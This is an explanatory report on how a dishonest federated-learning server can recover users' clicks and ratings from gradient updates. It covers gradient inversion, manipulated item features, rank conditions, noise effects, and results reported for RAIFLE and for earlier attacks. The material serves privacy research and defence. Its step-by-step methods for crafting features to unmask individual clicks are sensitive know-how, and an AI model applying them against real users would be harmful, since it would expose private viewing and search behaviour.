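# Can a server that controls input features reconstruct more private data from federated gradient updates?

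## How federated updates reveal clicks, and what the server controls

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays on many people's devices. To improve a film recommender, for example, a company's server sends the model to users' phones instead of collecting their viewing records and training on them centrally. Each phone trains the model for a while on its own user's records and sends back an update, meaning the gradient or the changed model weights.

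The privacy of federated learning depends on how much the server can infer from an update, which is sometimes a great deal. In recommendation and search, the server has a further advantage because it chooses the items the user reacts to and supplies the feature values that describe them to the model. A dishonest operator could try to set those values so that the update reveals more.

*A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard training round. The server picks a sample of devices and sends them the current weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Each device runs the model on its local data and measures the error against what the user actually did. It then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the error would rise or fall as each weight changed. The device shifts every weight a little in the direction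 that lowers the error, perhaps repeats this over several passes, and returns either the gradient or the new weights. The server averages what the devices return into the shared model and starts again. Some recommenders keep part of the model on the device, usually the list of numbers that represents the user's tastes.

Suppose one feature of a film measures how much horror it contains, and the model gives a user a 50% chance of clicking on a very bloody one. If she clicks, training raises the horror weight. If she scrolls past, training lowers it. Anyone who knows the film and the starting weights can tell whether she clicked from the sign of the change in that weight. With forty films, this is harder because they all affect the same weights and the phone sends only the total change. Recovering the individual clicks amounts to solving simultaneous equations if the model is a simple linear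 one, but usually requires a search if it is a neural network.

### Working backwards from an update

Researchers call that search gradient inversion, or gradient matching. Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr, in *RAIFLE*, a paper on attacks against recommendation and search systems from the 2025 NDSS security conference, give the general form. The server looks for the candidate data X′ that minimises

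dist(∇(X′), ∇(X)) + ρ(X′)

where ∇(X) is the gradient the device sent, ∇(X′) is the gradient that training on the guess would have produced, and dist is some measure of the gap between them, such as the sum of squared differences. The last term, ρ, penalises implausible guesses. For photographs it might punish speckle.

When the only secret is a list of clicks, the problem shrinks to finding the guess I′ that minimises

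L(θ̂, g(X, θ, I′))

Here X is the item features, θ is the weights the server sent out, θ̂ is the weights the device returned, g is the device's training procedure, and L is the measure of mismatch. The server already has everything in that expression except I′.

For a page of ten search results, the server starts with ten random numbers, each a guess at whether the user clicked on a particular result. It runs the training procedure with these guesses to produce a simulated update, then compares that with the real one. Automatic differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks, shows whether raising or lowering each number would narrow the gap between the two updates. The server adjusts all ten numbers and repeats the process until the gap stops shrinking. If result three ends up at 0.97 and result seven at 0.04, the server infers that the user clicked on result three and skipped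 result seven.

Trying every combination of clicks would also work for ten results, which have only 1,024 possible click patterns, but forty results have about a trillion. The search by small adjustments avoids testing them all, but it needs a training procedure that accepts fractional clicks, such as 0.6, and most do not. Pham and colleagues solve this by rewriting the procedure only on the server, while the phones keep running the original.

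To use this method, the server has to know the device's training procedure well enough to imitate it, including details such as the step size. Even then, two different click patterns can produce the same update, and more searching cannot tell them apart. A close match therefore means that the server's guess is consistent with the update, but the guess may still be wrong.

The technique was developed on photographs. Engineers had argued that updates were too short-lived and too narrow to expose much, and the early attacks did little to contradict them because they worked mainly on small, shallow networks. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) changed how the mismatch between the two gradients was measured. They compared only the gradients' direction, reasoning that length mostly reflects how far training has progressed. With this change and a penalty on noisy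 images, they rebuilt recognisable photographs from the gradients of a trained 152-layer image classifier. The results were uneven, as the attack revealed much of two photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, but almost nothing of a photograph of a black swan. When they averaged the gradients of 100 images, they could still recover several of them.

Their server was honest-but-curious, meaning it could store and study each user's update but could not change the model or the protocol. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), this passive kind of inversion had by 2026 been extended to large batches, to leakage that builds up over several rounds and to language models. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) recovered text from batches of up to 16 sequences on one class of language model, with a word-overlap score of 60%.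 On another class, they still recovered meaningful text after adding mild privacy noise to the gradients.

### When the server supplies the inputs

Geiping and colleagues tried to reconstruct photographs from gradients, treating each photograph's label as known because earlier work had shown how to read it off the gradient. In federated recommendation and search systems, the server already knows the input features because it sent them, so it tries to recover the labels, which are the user's clicks.

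Pham and colleagues call this setting interaction-based federated learning. The server supplies the items, the user responds to them, and the user's device trains on the items and responses together. The responses, or interactions, are the only data the user contributes and the main data that needs protection.

In search ranking, a user types a query and the server returns a page of, say, ten results, each with features such as how often the query words occur in it. Suppose the user opens the second and fifth results. Her phone trains the ranking model to score those two above the ones she passed over, then sends the model update to the server. The server already has the query, the results and every feature, so it lacks only ten yes-or-no values for whether she opened each result. Reconstructing a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would instead require recovering 150,528 unknown numbers.

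Film recommendation adds one more unknown, a list of numbers private to each user. In the common design, the server keeps a list of numbers for each film, learned from how people respond to it, and shares these lists with all participants. Each phone keeps a matching list for its user and never shares it. Training adjusts both lists along with the model, so to reconstruct which films the user watched or rated, the server has to estimate the private list at the same time.

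Pham and colleagues give two reasons for a company to avoid seeing clicks on its own service. A search engine has done its job once it delivers the results, so it does not need to know which link the user opened. A company that holds click records can also leak them, by accident or on purpose. Viewing and rating histories can reveal a person's age or gender, and sometimes who the person is. The first reason seems weaker to me for streaming.

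 A streaming service has to send the film that the user picks, so there only the ratings could stay secret.

### What a dishonest server can change

The attacker in *RAIFLE* is the server. It knows which items each user saw, the model weights it sent out, and the training procedure. It can alter the items' features before the device trains on them, and it receives the resulting update. It does not see users' interactions with the items and has no direct access to their devices. If a system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of many users' updates, the attacker must first bypass it.

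Pham and colleagues defend these assumptions on practical grounds. A server that picks the results will normally know what it picked. Cryptographic methods can fetch an item without revealing which one, but they need too much computation to run at scale. Companies also try out new features all the time, so a change in the features is easy to explain away. This is not evidence that any company has changed features in order to expose clicks.

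In feature manipulation, the server changes the numbers that describe each item so that each has its own recognisable effect on the update. A film, its title and its poster can all stay the same, so the user may not notice, at least where the numbers are sent separately from what appears on the screen. Feature manipulation is easy to confuse with choosing which items to show, which every recommender does. A curious server could in principle choose films so unlike one another that their effects on the weights barely overlap, while still describing each film truthfully.

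A server that can change neither the items nor their features might still reorder the page. People click more on the items at the top, so the order gives the server a hint about which items were clicked. Pham and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it unsolved, because their search relies on small numerical adjustments and the order of items can't be changed gradually.

In weight manipulation, the server alters the model rather than the items, changing either its weights or, as *ARES* (2026) notes of many such attacks, its architecture. It therefore also works in ordinary federated learning, where users supply their own data. The server can also use fake users to isolate one person's update. It fills a round with participants it controls and has them all send zeros, so the sum over the group equals the one real user's update. This does not make the update any easier to invert.

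### Scoring the guesses

Most results on these attacks are reported as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the attacker scores a randomly chosen clicked item higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one.

Say a user saw five results and clicked on A and D. The attacker's search ends with these scores:

| Result | Clicked? | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 |
| B | no | 0.6 |
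| C | no | 0.2 |
| D | yes | 0.4 |
| E | no | 0.1 |

Two clicked results (A and D) and three unclicked ones (B, C and E) make six pairs. A scores above B, C and E. D scores above C and E but below B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5, and 1.0 would mean that every clicked result scored above every unclicked one.

Pham and colleagues chose AUC because it needs no cut-off between "clicked" and "not clicked" and gives the two groups equal weight. But when clicks are rare, a high AUC can make an attack look better than it is. If a user clicked on one result out of 101, an AUC of 0.9 means the attack ranked ten unclicked results above the clicked one.

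### Whether anyone runs such systems

In the first version of the paper, in October 2023, Pham and colleagues wrote that federated recommenders and rankers had no real-world deployments. The published version omits that sentence and describes growing popularity in industry as well as academia, but they repeated the claim on the slides for their 2025 conference talk.

It was already out of date in 2023. The messaging app LINE suggests stickers as people type, and it uses federated learning to train the ranking of those suggestions. A LINE research presentation dates the release to late September 2022. The company announced the feature in August 2023, in *Improvement to sticker suggestions using privacy preservation technologies* (2023), two months before the first version of *RAIFLE*. *Privacy Preserving Technologies*, an undated page from LY Corporation, which now runs LINE, describes the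 same system and was still online in January 2026.

The system described in *Sticker Recommendation Using Federated Learning* (Kikuchi, 2022) closely fits the definition of interaction-based federated learning. The server narrows a million stickers to about 100 candidates and computes the features of each one. The phone ranks the candidates and, while idle and charging, trains on which of the displayed stickers the user picked. It then adds noise to the resulting update and uploads it without a user identifier.

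So LINE's server controls the features, but it has less information than the attacker in *RAIFLE*. The phone itself matches stickers to the typed words, so the server has only the list of candidates and no record of which ones appeared on the screen. The noise gave little protection at first. Kikuchi described the setting in November 2022 as a weak value, meant for testing whether the system would work. LINE also conceded in a footnote that the technology did not change its existing data handling and did "not immediately improve privacy".

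Beyond LINE, most of the evidence comes from trials, and none of the systems described here is a web search engine. *Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026) reports on a live federated film recommender that ran for 53 days, from January to March 2026, with 22 participants and a catalogue of 8,807 titles. Slokom and Bellogin believe it is among the first to be studied in live use over time. The system limited the size of each update and added noise before averaging. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, by Smiroldo, Litton and colleagues at Apple, describes an app-selection model trained on devices and presents the result as a demonstration of feasibility. Mi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research on federated recommenders still kept to basic scenarios, and that this severely limited deployment.

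## A three-item example: when clicks can be solved for from an update

When a phone trains a linear model, its user's clicks affect the update only through the sum of the feature lists of the items she clicked. The server can solve for the clicks if no other set of clicks gives the same sum. Since the server supplies the features, it has a lot of control over whether the sum is unique to one set of clicks.

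A linear model scores an item by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Write xᵢ for the feature list of item i, θ for the weights, and yᵢ for the user's response, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The item's score is then xᵢ·θ. Under squared loss, training tries to shrink the sum of (xᵢ·θ − yᵢ)² over all the items. Differentiating that sum with respect to weight j gives 2Σᵢ xᵢⱼ(xᵢ·θ − yᵢ), because weight j affects an item's score only through the item's jth feature. Stacking the feature lists into a table X, with one row per item, puts all these derivatives on one line:

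g = 2Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

From here on, g is the gradient itself, y is the list of clicks, and Xᵀ is the table X with its rows turned into columns. *Modulated learning for private and distributed regression with just a single sample* (Vepakomma, Reisizadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for linear regression, divided by twice the number of examples.

The server knows X and θ, so it can rearrange the formula to get Xᵀy = XᵀXθ − g/2. If the weights start at zero, Xᵀy is −g/2. Since y has a one for each clicked item and a zero for each of the others, Xᵀy is the sum of the clicked items' features. A phone that returns its new weights reveals the same sum, because one training step of size η changes the weights by −ηg.

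The starting weights affect the update only through the term XᵀXθ, which the server can calculate and remove. Changing them therefore doesn't help the server learn more in this model, although it can learn much more by changing the features.

### Three films

This example, which is not taken from a paper, uses a page with three films. The first feature marks horror, the second marks comedy, and the third counts the film's genre tags. A horror film has features x₁ = (1, 0, 1), a comedy has x₂ = (0, 1, 1), and a horror comedy has x₃ = (1, 1, 2). When the weights are zero, the server learns the following sums.

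| Films clicked | Sum the server learns |
|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) |
| horror | (1, 0, 1) |
| comedy | (0, 1, 1) |
| horror and comedy | (1, 1, 2) |
| horror comedy | (1, 1, 2) |
| horror and horror comedy | (2, 1, 3) |
| comedy and horror comedy | (1, 2, 3) |
| all three | (2, 2, 4) |

A user who clicks on the horror film and the comedy, y = (1, 1, 0), sends the same update as a user who clicks only on the horror comedy, y = (0, 0, 1). The gradient is (−2, −2, −4) in both cases.

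If the server replaces the features with the rows of the identity matrix, the films become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each film then has its own feature, and so its own weight. The first user's gradient is (−2, −2, 0) and the second user's is (0, 0, −2). The server divides each gradient by −2 to recover the clicks.

A much smaller lie would also work. If the server says the horror comedy has three genre tags instead of two, the film's features become (1, 1, 3), which no longer equal the other two films' features added together. Each possible set of clicks then gives a different sum, even though the server has changed only one of the nine numbers. But the smaller lie makes the server's reconstruction more sensitive to noise.

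### The convexity theorem

Pham and colleagues prove a theorem that extends this reasoning beyond linear models. It applies to the search from the previous section, in which the server adjusts guessed clicks until a simulated update matches the real one. The theorem assumes that the server measures the mismatch by squared distance and that the simulated update is a twice-differentiable function of the guessed clicks. If the second derivative is zero, so that the update changes linearly with the guesses, then the mismatch is a convex function of the guesses.

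A convex function is shaped like a bowl, possibly with a flat bottom, so a search that keeps moving downhill will approach the lowest value wherever it starts. If the bottom is flat, many guesses fit equally well. The bottom is a single point if and only if the matrix of first derivatives, which records how each click affects each weight's update, has rank m, where m is the number of items. The rank is the number of rows left after removing rows one at a time until none is a combination of the others. Pham and colleagues stated this rank condition as a second theorem in the 2023 version of the paper.

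For the linear model, this matrix is −2X. The true film features have rank 2, because the third row is the sum of the first two, so the error has no unique minimum. If the user clicked on the horror film and the comedy, every guess of the form (1 − t, 1 − t, t) matches the update perfectly. Plain gradient descent from (0, 0, 0) ends at (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), where the score is higher for the film she skipped than for the two she clicked.

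Since the rank of X can't exceed the number of features, the server can recover at most 46 unrestricted values from each update of a linear model with 46 features. Pham and colleagues suggest that the server keep the number of items below the number of features or weights and remove any collinearity (redundancy) among the features. Strictly speaking, only redundancy among the items matters. A duplicated feature does no harm if enough independent ones remain, but the condition fails if one item's features are a linear combination of other items' features.

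A neural network can also meet the condition if the phone takes a single gradient step under squared loss. Let J be a table with one row per item, listing how fast that item's score changes with each weight. J replaces X in the gradient and has as many columns as the network has weights, so the condition can hold with many more items. Logistic loss, the usual choice for predicting clicks, also works because its gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), where p holds the predicted click probabilities, and this is again a straight-line function of the clicks. Pham and colleagues mention only squared loss here, but the extension to logistic loss follows directly from their theorem.

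When the rank condition holds, the server doesn't need to search at all. In the notation used here, the closed-form solution in the paper's appendix is

y′ = f − ½(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jg

where y′ is the reconstructed list of clicks and f holds the items' scores under the weights the server sent. For the linear model, f is Xθ and J is X. With identity features and zero weights, the formula reduces to −g/2, as before. The appendix uses the symbol θ̂ for the gradient in this formula, although elsewhere in the paper θ̂ means the returned weights. Anyone applying it to returned weights has to convert them to a gradient first.

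A unique best guess can still be wrong. Pham and colleagues point out that they have no guarantee about the update, so they cannot prove that the solution matches the user's real clicks. Suppose the server in the identity example believes that the phone's step size is 0.1 when it is really 0.05. The formula then turns clicks of (1, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0). The AUC would be perfect because the order is right, but the values leave it unclear whether the user clicked on the first two films. Noise added by the phone would also shift the solution, though it would still be unique.

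### Why yes-or-no clicks can need fewer features

The rank condition applies to unrestricted real values, but a click can only be 0 or 1. Even with the true film features, six of the eight possible sets of clicks each give a unique sum. A server that tried all eight would fail to identify the clicks only for the two sets that share a sum.

The search by small adjustments gets the same benefit if it keeps its guesses between 0 and 1. In the 2023 version, Pham and colleagues did this by passing each number through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output stays within that range. Suppose the user clicked only on the horror film. The guesses that match her update are (1 − t, −t, t), and any t other than zero puts at least one number outside the range. The bounded search therefore has a single answer even though the rank is only 2. However, the sigmoid makes the mismatch non-convex in the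 numbers the server adjusts, and progress slows where the curve flattens near 0 and 1.

One feature can be enough to recover the clicks on all three films (another example worked here). If the films have the values 1, 2 and 4, the sum ranges from 0 to 7, and its binary digits show which films the user clicked on. A sum of 5, for example, means the user clicked on the first and third. Values of 1, 1 and 2 don't work, because a sum of 2 could come from the first two films or from the third alone. Both sets of features have rank 1, so the rank condition cannot distinguish them.

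The server would have to decode the binary digits directly, because the search by small adjustments would probably miss the answer. For a sum of 4, the guess (0.5, 0.5, 0.625) is within the limits and fits as well as the true clicks (0, 0, 1).

This trick also needs high precision. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number only up to about 16.8 million, which is enough for 24 items. If the server's features could be no larger than 1, the smallest of forty values would be about two trillionths, and even slight noise would hide it.

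### Noise and nearly identical items

Noise also matters when the rank condition holds. Suppose that independent random noise with standard deviation σ reaches every entry of the gradient, so that the server receives g + e instead of g. In the linear model, the closed form turns the g part back into the true clicks and leaves an error of −½(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xe. Since the covariance of e is σ² times the identity matrix, the covariance of the error is

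¼(XXᵀ)⁻¹X(σ²I)Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ = (σ²/4)(XXᵀ)⁻¹

This report's derivation is a standard least-squares calculation. Vepakomma and colleagues note that least squares attains the Cramér–Rao bound when the noise is Gaussian, so no unbiased method has a smaller variance. A server can still recover the clicks with fewer mistakes by using the fact that each is 0 or 1.

*Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* (2023) gives a more general version for neural networks. A small disturbance δ in the gradient shifts the recovered data by about (JJᵀ)⁻¹Jδ, where J now describes how the gradient changes with the private data. Adding noise to the gradient therefore protects the data best when some change in the data barely alters the gradient.

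XXᵀ measures how much each pair of items overlaps. Suppose two items have feature vectors of length 1, separated by an angle φ. The error in each recovered click then has a standard deviation of σ/(2 sin φ). If σ is 0.1 and the vectors are at right angles, the standard deviation is 0.05, and a server that rounds each value to 0 or 1 will almost never be wrong. At an angle of about six degrees, the standard deviation rises to 0.5, and the server misreads each click about 16% of the time.

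In that second case, the errors in the two clicks nearly cancel when added, so the sum of the clicks has an error of only 0.05, while the difference between them has an error of 1. The server can tell that the user clicked on one of two similar films, but often can't tell which. If both films are about the same illness, that is enough to reveal the sensitive information.

By the same formula, the single false genre tag, which changes the horror comedy's features to (1, 1, 3), makes the errors for the first two films about 2.4 times as large as with identity features, and the error for the third about 1.7 times as large. A subtle change to the features is therefore enough when the update is exact, but a noisy update requires a more drastic change.

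A server can also reduce the error from fixed noise by scaling up the features. Multiplying every feature by ten cuts the error to a tenth. *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries* (Filmus, Moran and Nesterova, 2026) rules this out in its theory by requiring every question to have length 1, since an attacker could otherwise "cheat" by scaling questions up. Systems that add noise for differential privacy, a formal limit on what an update can reveal, usually cap the update's length first by having the phone scale down any gradient that is too long.

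### Several training steps

Phones often take more than one step before replying. For a linear model this changes little, as a short calculation worked here shows. Each full pass over the items replaces the weights θ with

(I − 2ηXᵀX)θ + 2ηXᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. The clicks enter by addition and only ever meet numbers that the server knows, so the final weights are still a straight-line function of y after any number of steps. The server can calculate that function and invert it as before. Extra passes don't separate clicks that collide, either. The horror film and the comedy give the same Xᵀy as the horror comedy, so the two users' weights stay identical throughout.

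Splitting the items into batches can make the two users' updates differ. Suppose the phone trains on the first two films, then on the third, with a step size of 0.01 and weights starting at zero. Clicks on the first two films give final weights of 0.0176 × (1, 1, 2), while a click on the horror comedy alone gives 0.02 × (1, 1, 2). A server that knew the order of the batches could tell these users apart. The final weights still lie in a two-dimensional space, though, so they can't determine three unrestricted values.

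In a neural network, the first step is a linear function of the clicks, but the second is not. The smallest two-layer network scores an item with a single feature x as a·b·x, where a and b are its weights. Let both start at 1, and let s be the sum of the clicked items' features. After one step, both weights equal 1 + 2η(s − q), where q is the sum of the squared features over all the items. The gradient for the second step contains the cube of that weight, so it includes terms in s² and s³, which multiply different items' clicks together. The second derivative is therefore no longer zero, and the theorem no longer applies. The search may still work, especially with small steps, because the nonlinear terms shrink faster than the step size, but it is not guaranteed to avoid local minima that give the wrong clicks.

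This leaves most of the experiments by Pham and colleagues outside their theorem. Their search-ranking model learns from pairs of results, which also multiplies clicks together. Their film and game recommenders use a neural network and the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step using earlier gradients. Their image-ranking tests include a linear model trained by ordinary gradient descent with a pointwise loss, which scores each item separately. The theorem covers that case if the loss is squared error. For the other cases, the evidence for the attack is experimental.

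### Earlier work on linear reconstruction

Researchers had studied Xᵀy for years before anyone applied it to federated learning. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) considers a database that holds one secret bit per person. An attacker names a subset of the people and receives the number of ones in it, with some noise added. In a federated update, each feature can serve as one such query. If a feature is 1 for some items and 0 for the others, its entry in Xᵀy is the number of clicks among the items marked 1, and one update can include a count like this for every feature.

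Dinur and Nissim showed that protecting such a database of n people requires large amounts of noise. If the noise in every answer grows more slowly than √n, an attacker who asks about random subsets can recover all but a vanishing fraction of the bits in a practical amount of time. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so keeping errors well below 100 would put the data at risk. Dwork and Yekhanin recount in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* that this attack takes on the order of n log² n questions. With 2ⁿ questions, which is impractical for any large database, an attacker would succeed against any noise that grows more slowly than n.

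This attacker chooses its questions by picking subsets at random. Dwork and Yekhanin improved on this by designing the questions with a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal, so XXᵀ is zero off the diagonal. Their attack needs exactly n questions and much less computing, and it doesn't depend on chance. The noise threshold is still √n. Of the older attackers, theirs most resembles a server that designs its own features.

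The error formula shows where √n comes from, and a comparison worked out for this report shows why identity features aren't always the best choice. With n items and n features in a Hadamard pattern, XXᵀ is n times the identity matrix, so each recovered click has an error of σ/(2√n). With identity features, the error is σ/2. For 100 items and noise of σ = 2, the Hadamard features give an error of 0.1, and rounding recovers nearly every click. The identity features give an error of 1, and rounding misreads about 31% of clicks. Both designs keep the items fully separate and use no number larger than 1, but the Hadamard design spreads each click over all 100 weights. A cap on the update's length would cancel this advantage, because the Hadamard gradient is ten times as long.

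Filmus and colleagues studied how accurately an attacker can recover a secret list of d real numbers by asking questions. The attacker picks each question after seeing the earlier answers, and an adversary may shift every answer by up to δ. As the number of questions grows, the best worst-case error falls toward a minimum of √(2d/(d+1))·δ, which is about 1.41δ for large d. Getting close to that minimum takes a number of questions exponential in d. Unless the phone later trains on the same clicks again, a federated server has a harder task, because it must fix all its features before it sees the update.

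Questions about hand-picked subsets can seem artificial, because a statistical office doesn't usually let outsiders assign a number to each person. Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012) pointed this out in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* and looked for attacks that used ordinary published statistics. A server that supplies item features doesn't face this obstacle, because it already assigns numbers to each item.

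In their setting, the attacker knows many harmless facts about each of n people, and the secret is one bit per person, such as whether they have a disease. The curator publishes regression coefficients that relate the facts to the secret. The gradient is zero at the best-fitting coefficients, so for linear regression Xᵀy = XᵀXθ, where θ now holds the published coefficients. Because the attacker knows X, they can compute Xᵀy, the same sum that a federated server gets from an update. Logistic regression gives a similar equation, with predicted probabilities on the right-hand side.

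Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that this is dangerous when the curator publishes a separate one-variable regression for each fact and there are at least twice as many facts as people. If the noise in each coefficient shrinks faster than 1/√n, an attacker can recover nearly all the secret bits. This is equivalent to the √n threshold for sums, because turning a coefficient back into a sum multiplies its noise by up to n. A variant of the attack works even when a constant fraction of the coefficients are arbitrarily wrong.

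Their attacker doesn't choose the features, which the proof assumes are independent random numbers. This makes it very unlikely that any person's features are close to a combination of other people's. So a server with plentiful and varied features could recover clicks from a linear model without altering anything. Altering the features helps the server when the original ones are too few for the number of items, or when they overlap as the genre tags do. Features that describe real search results on the same page probably overlap a good deal.

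*Federated Art Chase* (October 2026) also found heavy leakage without manipulation. Users trained only the final linear layer of an image classifier on their own sketches. After one training step, a single user's update revealed almost completely which categories of drawing she had trained on. This is easier than recovering clicks, because the attacker only had to learn which labels were present, not match each label to an item.

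## Film and game recommendations: clicks recovered without changing the items

A film recommender usually learns a separate list of numbers for each film. A phone that trains on forty films returns forty changed lists, so the server receives the effects of the user's clicks already separated by film. Pham and colleagues did not manipulate any features in their recommendation experiments, because their attack was already close to perfect.

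### One update per film

Collaborative filtering uses the behaviour of other users to predict what a user will like, and needs no description of the films. Each user has a private list of numbers, called a user embedding, and each film has a shared list, called an item embedding. In the common form of collaborative filtering, matrix factorisation, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the user's predicted interest in the film. The numbers have no preset meaning. Training adjusts them until the predictions fit the viewing records, and films that appeal to the same people end up with similar embeddings.

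Ammad-ud-din, Ivannikova and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Collaborative Filtering for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Recommendation System*, introduced what they believed was the first federated version. In it, each phone works out its own user embedding and sends back one gradient per film. Write x for the user embedding, y for the film's embedding, and p for the user's response, which is 1 if she watched the film and 0 otherwise. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient is

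c(p − x·y)x

where c is a weight that is larger for watched films. Every gradient is therefore the same list x multiplied by a single number. As long as the predicted score x·y lies between 0 and 1, that number is positive for a watched film and negative for an unwatched one, so the two sorts of film produce gradients that point in opposite directions.

Suppose a made-up user has the private embedding x = (0.8, 0.4), and three films have embeddings (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). She watches only the second. With c set to 1, her phone returns the gradients (−0.32, −0.16), (0.64, 0.32) and (−0.48, −0.24). The second film's gradient has the opposite sign from the others, but that alone doesn't show which group she watched. All three gradients lie along (2, 1), so x must be λ(2, 1) for some number λ. If the second film were unwatched, its gradient would require λ² to be −0.64, which is impossible.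 The other two films fit as unwatched with λ² = 0.16, and the second film's gradient then shows that λ is 0.4 rather than −0.4. No other set of clicks fits, so the server can recover both her clicks and her private embedding.

In the 2019 design, a phone returns a gradient for every film in the catalogue. In many later systems it changes only the embeddings of films in its local data, so if that data held only watched films, the list of changed embeddings would be the viewing history. *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* (2023) describes an attack of this kind, and another that worked out a user's ratings from her gradients in two consecutive rounds. Phones usually mix in a random sample of unwatched films, because the model needs negative examples. The changed embeddings then show which films the phone trained on, but the server still has to work out which ones the user watched.

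### Searching for the clicks and the user together

*Federated Neural Collaborative Filtering* (Perifanis and Efraimidis, 2021) added a neural network to the scoring step. In the variant that Pham and colleagues attacked, the network computes a score from the concatenated user and item embeddings. The phone keeps the user embedding and sends back the new network weights and an updated embedding for every item it trained on. Perifanis and Efraimidis had warned that such updates reveal preferences if the server can read them individually, so they built secure aggregation into their system. The attack experiments leave it out, so their results apply to a server that sees each user's update separately.

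The server runs the usual search, but guesses the user embedding as well as the clicks. It tries to shrink the sum of two mismatches, one for the network weights and one for the item embeddings.

In the 2023 version of the paper, Pham and colleagues got a mean AUC of 0.489, no better than chance, when they searched for the clicks alone in plain federated collaborative filtering on film ratings. Searching for the user embedding as well raised the AUC to 0.979, and the recovered embeddings were close to the real ones. For the neural version of the filtering, the same change raised the AUC only from 0.977 to 0.990, even though the recovered embeddings were much less accurate.

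The gradient formula suggests why. In the plain version, each gradient points along the user embedding, so a server with the wrong embedding matches against the wrong direction and may even mistake watched films for unwatched ones and vice versa. In the neural version, the direction comes largely from the network's weights, which the server sent out, and the user embedding mainly affects which parts of the network are active.

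The plain version may be even easier to attack than this experiment implies. In the algorithm of Ammad-ud-din and colleagues, the phone recomputes the user embedding each round from the item embeddings and the user's records, using a fixed formula. A server could therefore calculate the embedding for any guessed set of clicks without searching for it separately.

### The MovieLens and Steam results

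For the published version, Pham and colleagues used two standard datasets. MovieLens-100K has 943 users and 1,682 films, averaging 106 ratings per user. Steam-200K covers video games, with 12,393 users and 5,155 games, averaging 10.4 interactions per user. The experiment counted any recorded interaction as a click, so it didn't test whether the server could tell five-star ratings from one-star ratings. For every clicked item, the simulated phone added four random unclicked ones. It then trained for 20 passes with the Adam optimiser, using 64-number embeddings and a network with three hidden layers.

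An average MovieLens user would therefore train on about 530 films. The server must find 530 clicks and 64 embedding values, and the returned item embeddings alone give it 33,920 numbers to match, far more than the rank condition requires. Pham and colleagues note that the item embeddings are enough without the network weights.

They attacked each user once:

| AUC across users | MovieLens | Steam |
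|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.998 | 0.960 |
| Median | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Standard deviation | 0.003 | 0.190 |

The MovieLens attack worked on nearly every user. The Steam scores have an oddly large spread, with a mean of 0.960 and a standard deviation of 0.190. Scores between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above 0.196, and they reach that limit only if every score is exactly 0 or 1. The attack therefore ranked the games almost perfectly for about 96% of users and almost exactly backwards for the other 4%, or around 500 people. If it had been guessing for those users, the spread would have been much smaller.

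Users with very few games may account for this. A user with only one game trains on five items, and if the search gives that game the lowest of the five scores, the AUC is 0. If the server can't identify the users whose rankings are reversed, every result is somewhat uncertain, even though most are right.

The tests also start each user from random network weights and a random user embedding. A phone in a running system would receive a partly trained model, whose errors and gradients are generally smaller. Smaller gradients should matter little when the server sees the exact update, but they would matter if the phone added noise.

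### An earlier attack that guessed and checked

Researchers had already recovered clicks from this kind of system without changing anything the server sends. Membership inference means working out whether a record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that determine whether a user's history was used at all from attacks that determine whether one particular interaction was used, which can reveal more. *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack of the second kind that an honest-but-curious server can carry out.

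The server knows the learning rate and the ratio of clicked to unclicked items. It labels the user's items at random in that ratio and trains a stand-in model, or shadow model, on those labels. It then compares each item's embedding in the shadow model with the one the phone returned. The server keeps its labels for the 20% of items whose embeddings match most closely, guesses again for the rest, and repeats the process until it has picked out enough clicked items.

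The method assumes that an item's embedding moves to a similar place whenever its label is the same, even if the user embedding differs. Yuan and colleagues checked this by giving the server every label but one. It identified the missing label 93.9% of the time on MovieLens and 97.6% on Steam. The full attack is harder because at first most of the neighbouring labels are guesses too.

They scored it by F1, which combines the share of the attacker's picks that are right with the share of real clicks it finds. Their attack picks about as many items as the user clicked, so its F1 is roughly the share of correct picks, and random picking would score about 0.2. Pham and colleagues compared their own search with it, counting an item as clicked if its score was above 0.5:

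| Method | Defence | MovieLens F1 | Steam F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow models | no | 0.593 | 0.671 |
| Joint search | no | 0.983 | 0.923 |
| Shadow models | yes | 0.215 | 0.206 |
| Joint search | yes | 0.382 | 0.316 |
| Calling every item clicked | either | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The last row is simple arithmetic and comes from neither paper. One item in five was actually clicked, so labelling every item as clicked gives a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of one third.

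Without the defence, the joint search clearly does better, but its lead is smaller than the table shows. Pham and colleagues copied the shadow-model figures from the earlier paper instead of running that attack themselves. Yuan and colleagues report in an appendix that accepting 10% of labels per round instead of 20% raised their MovieLens score to nearly 0.8, but took more rounds.

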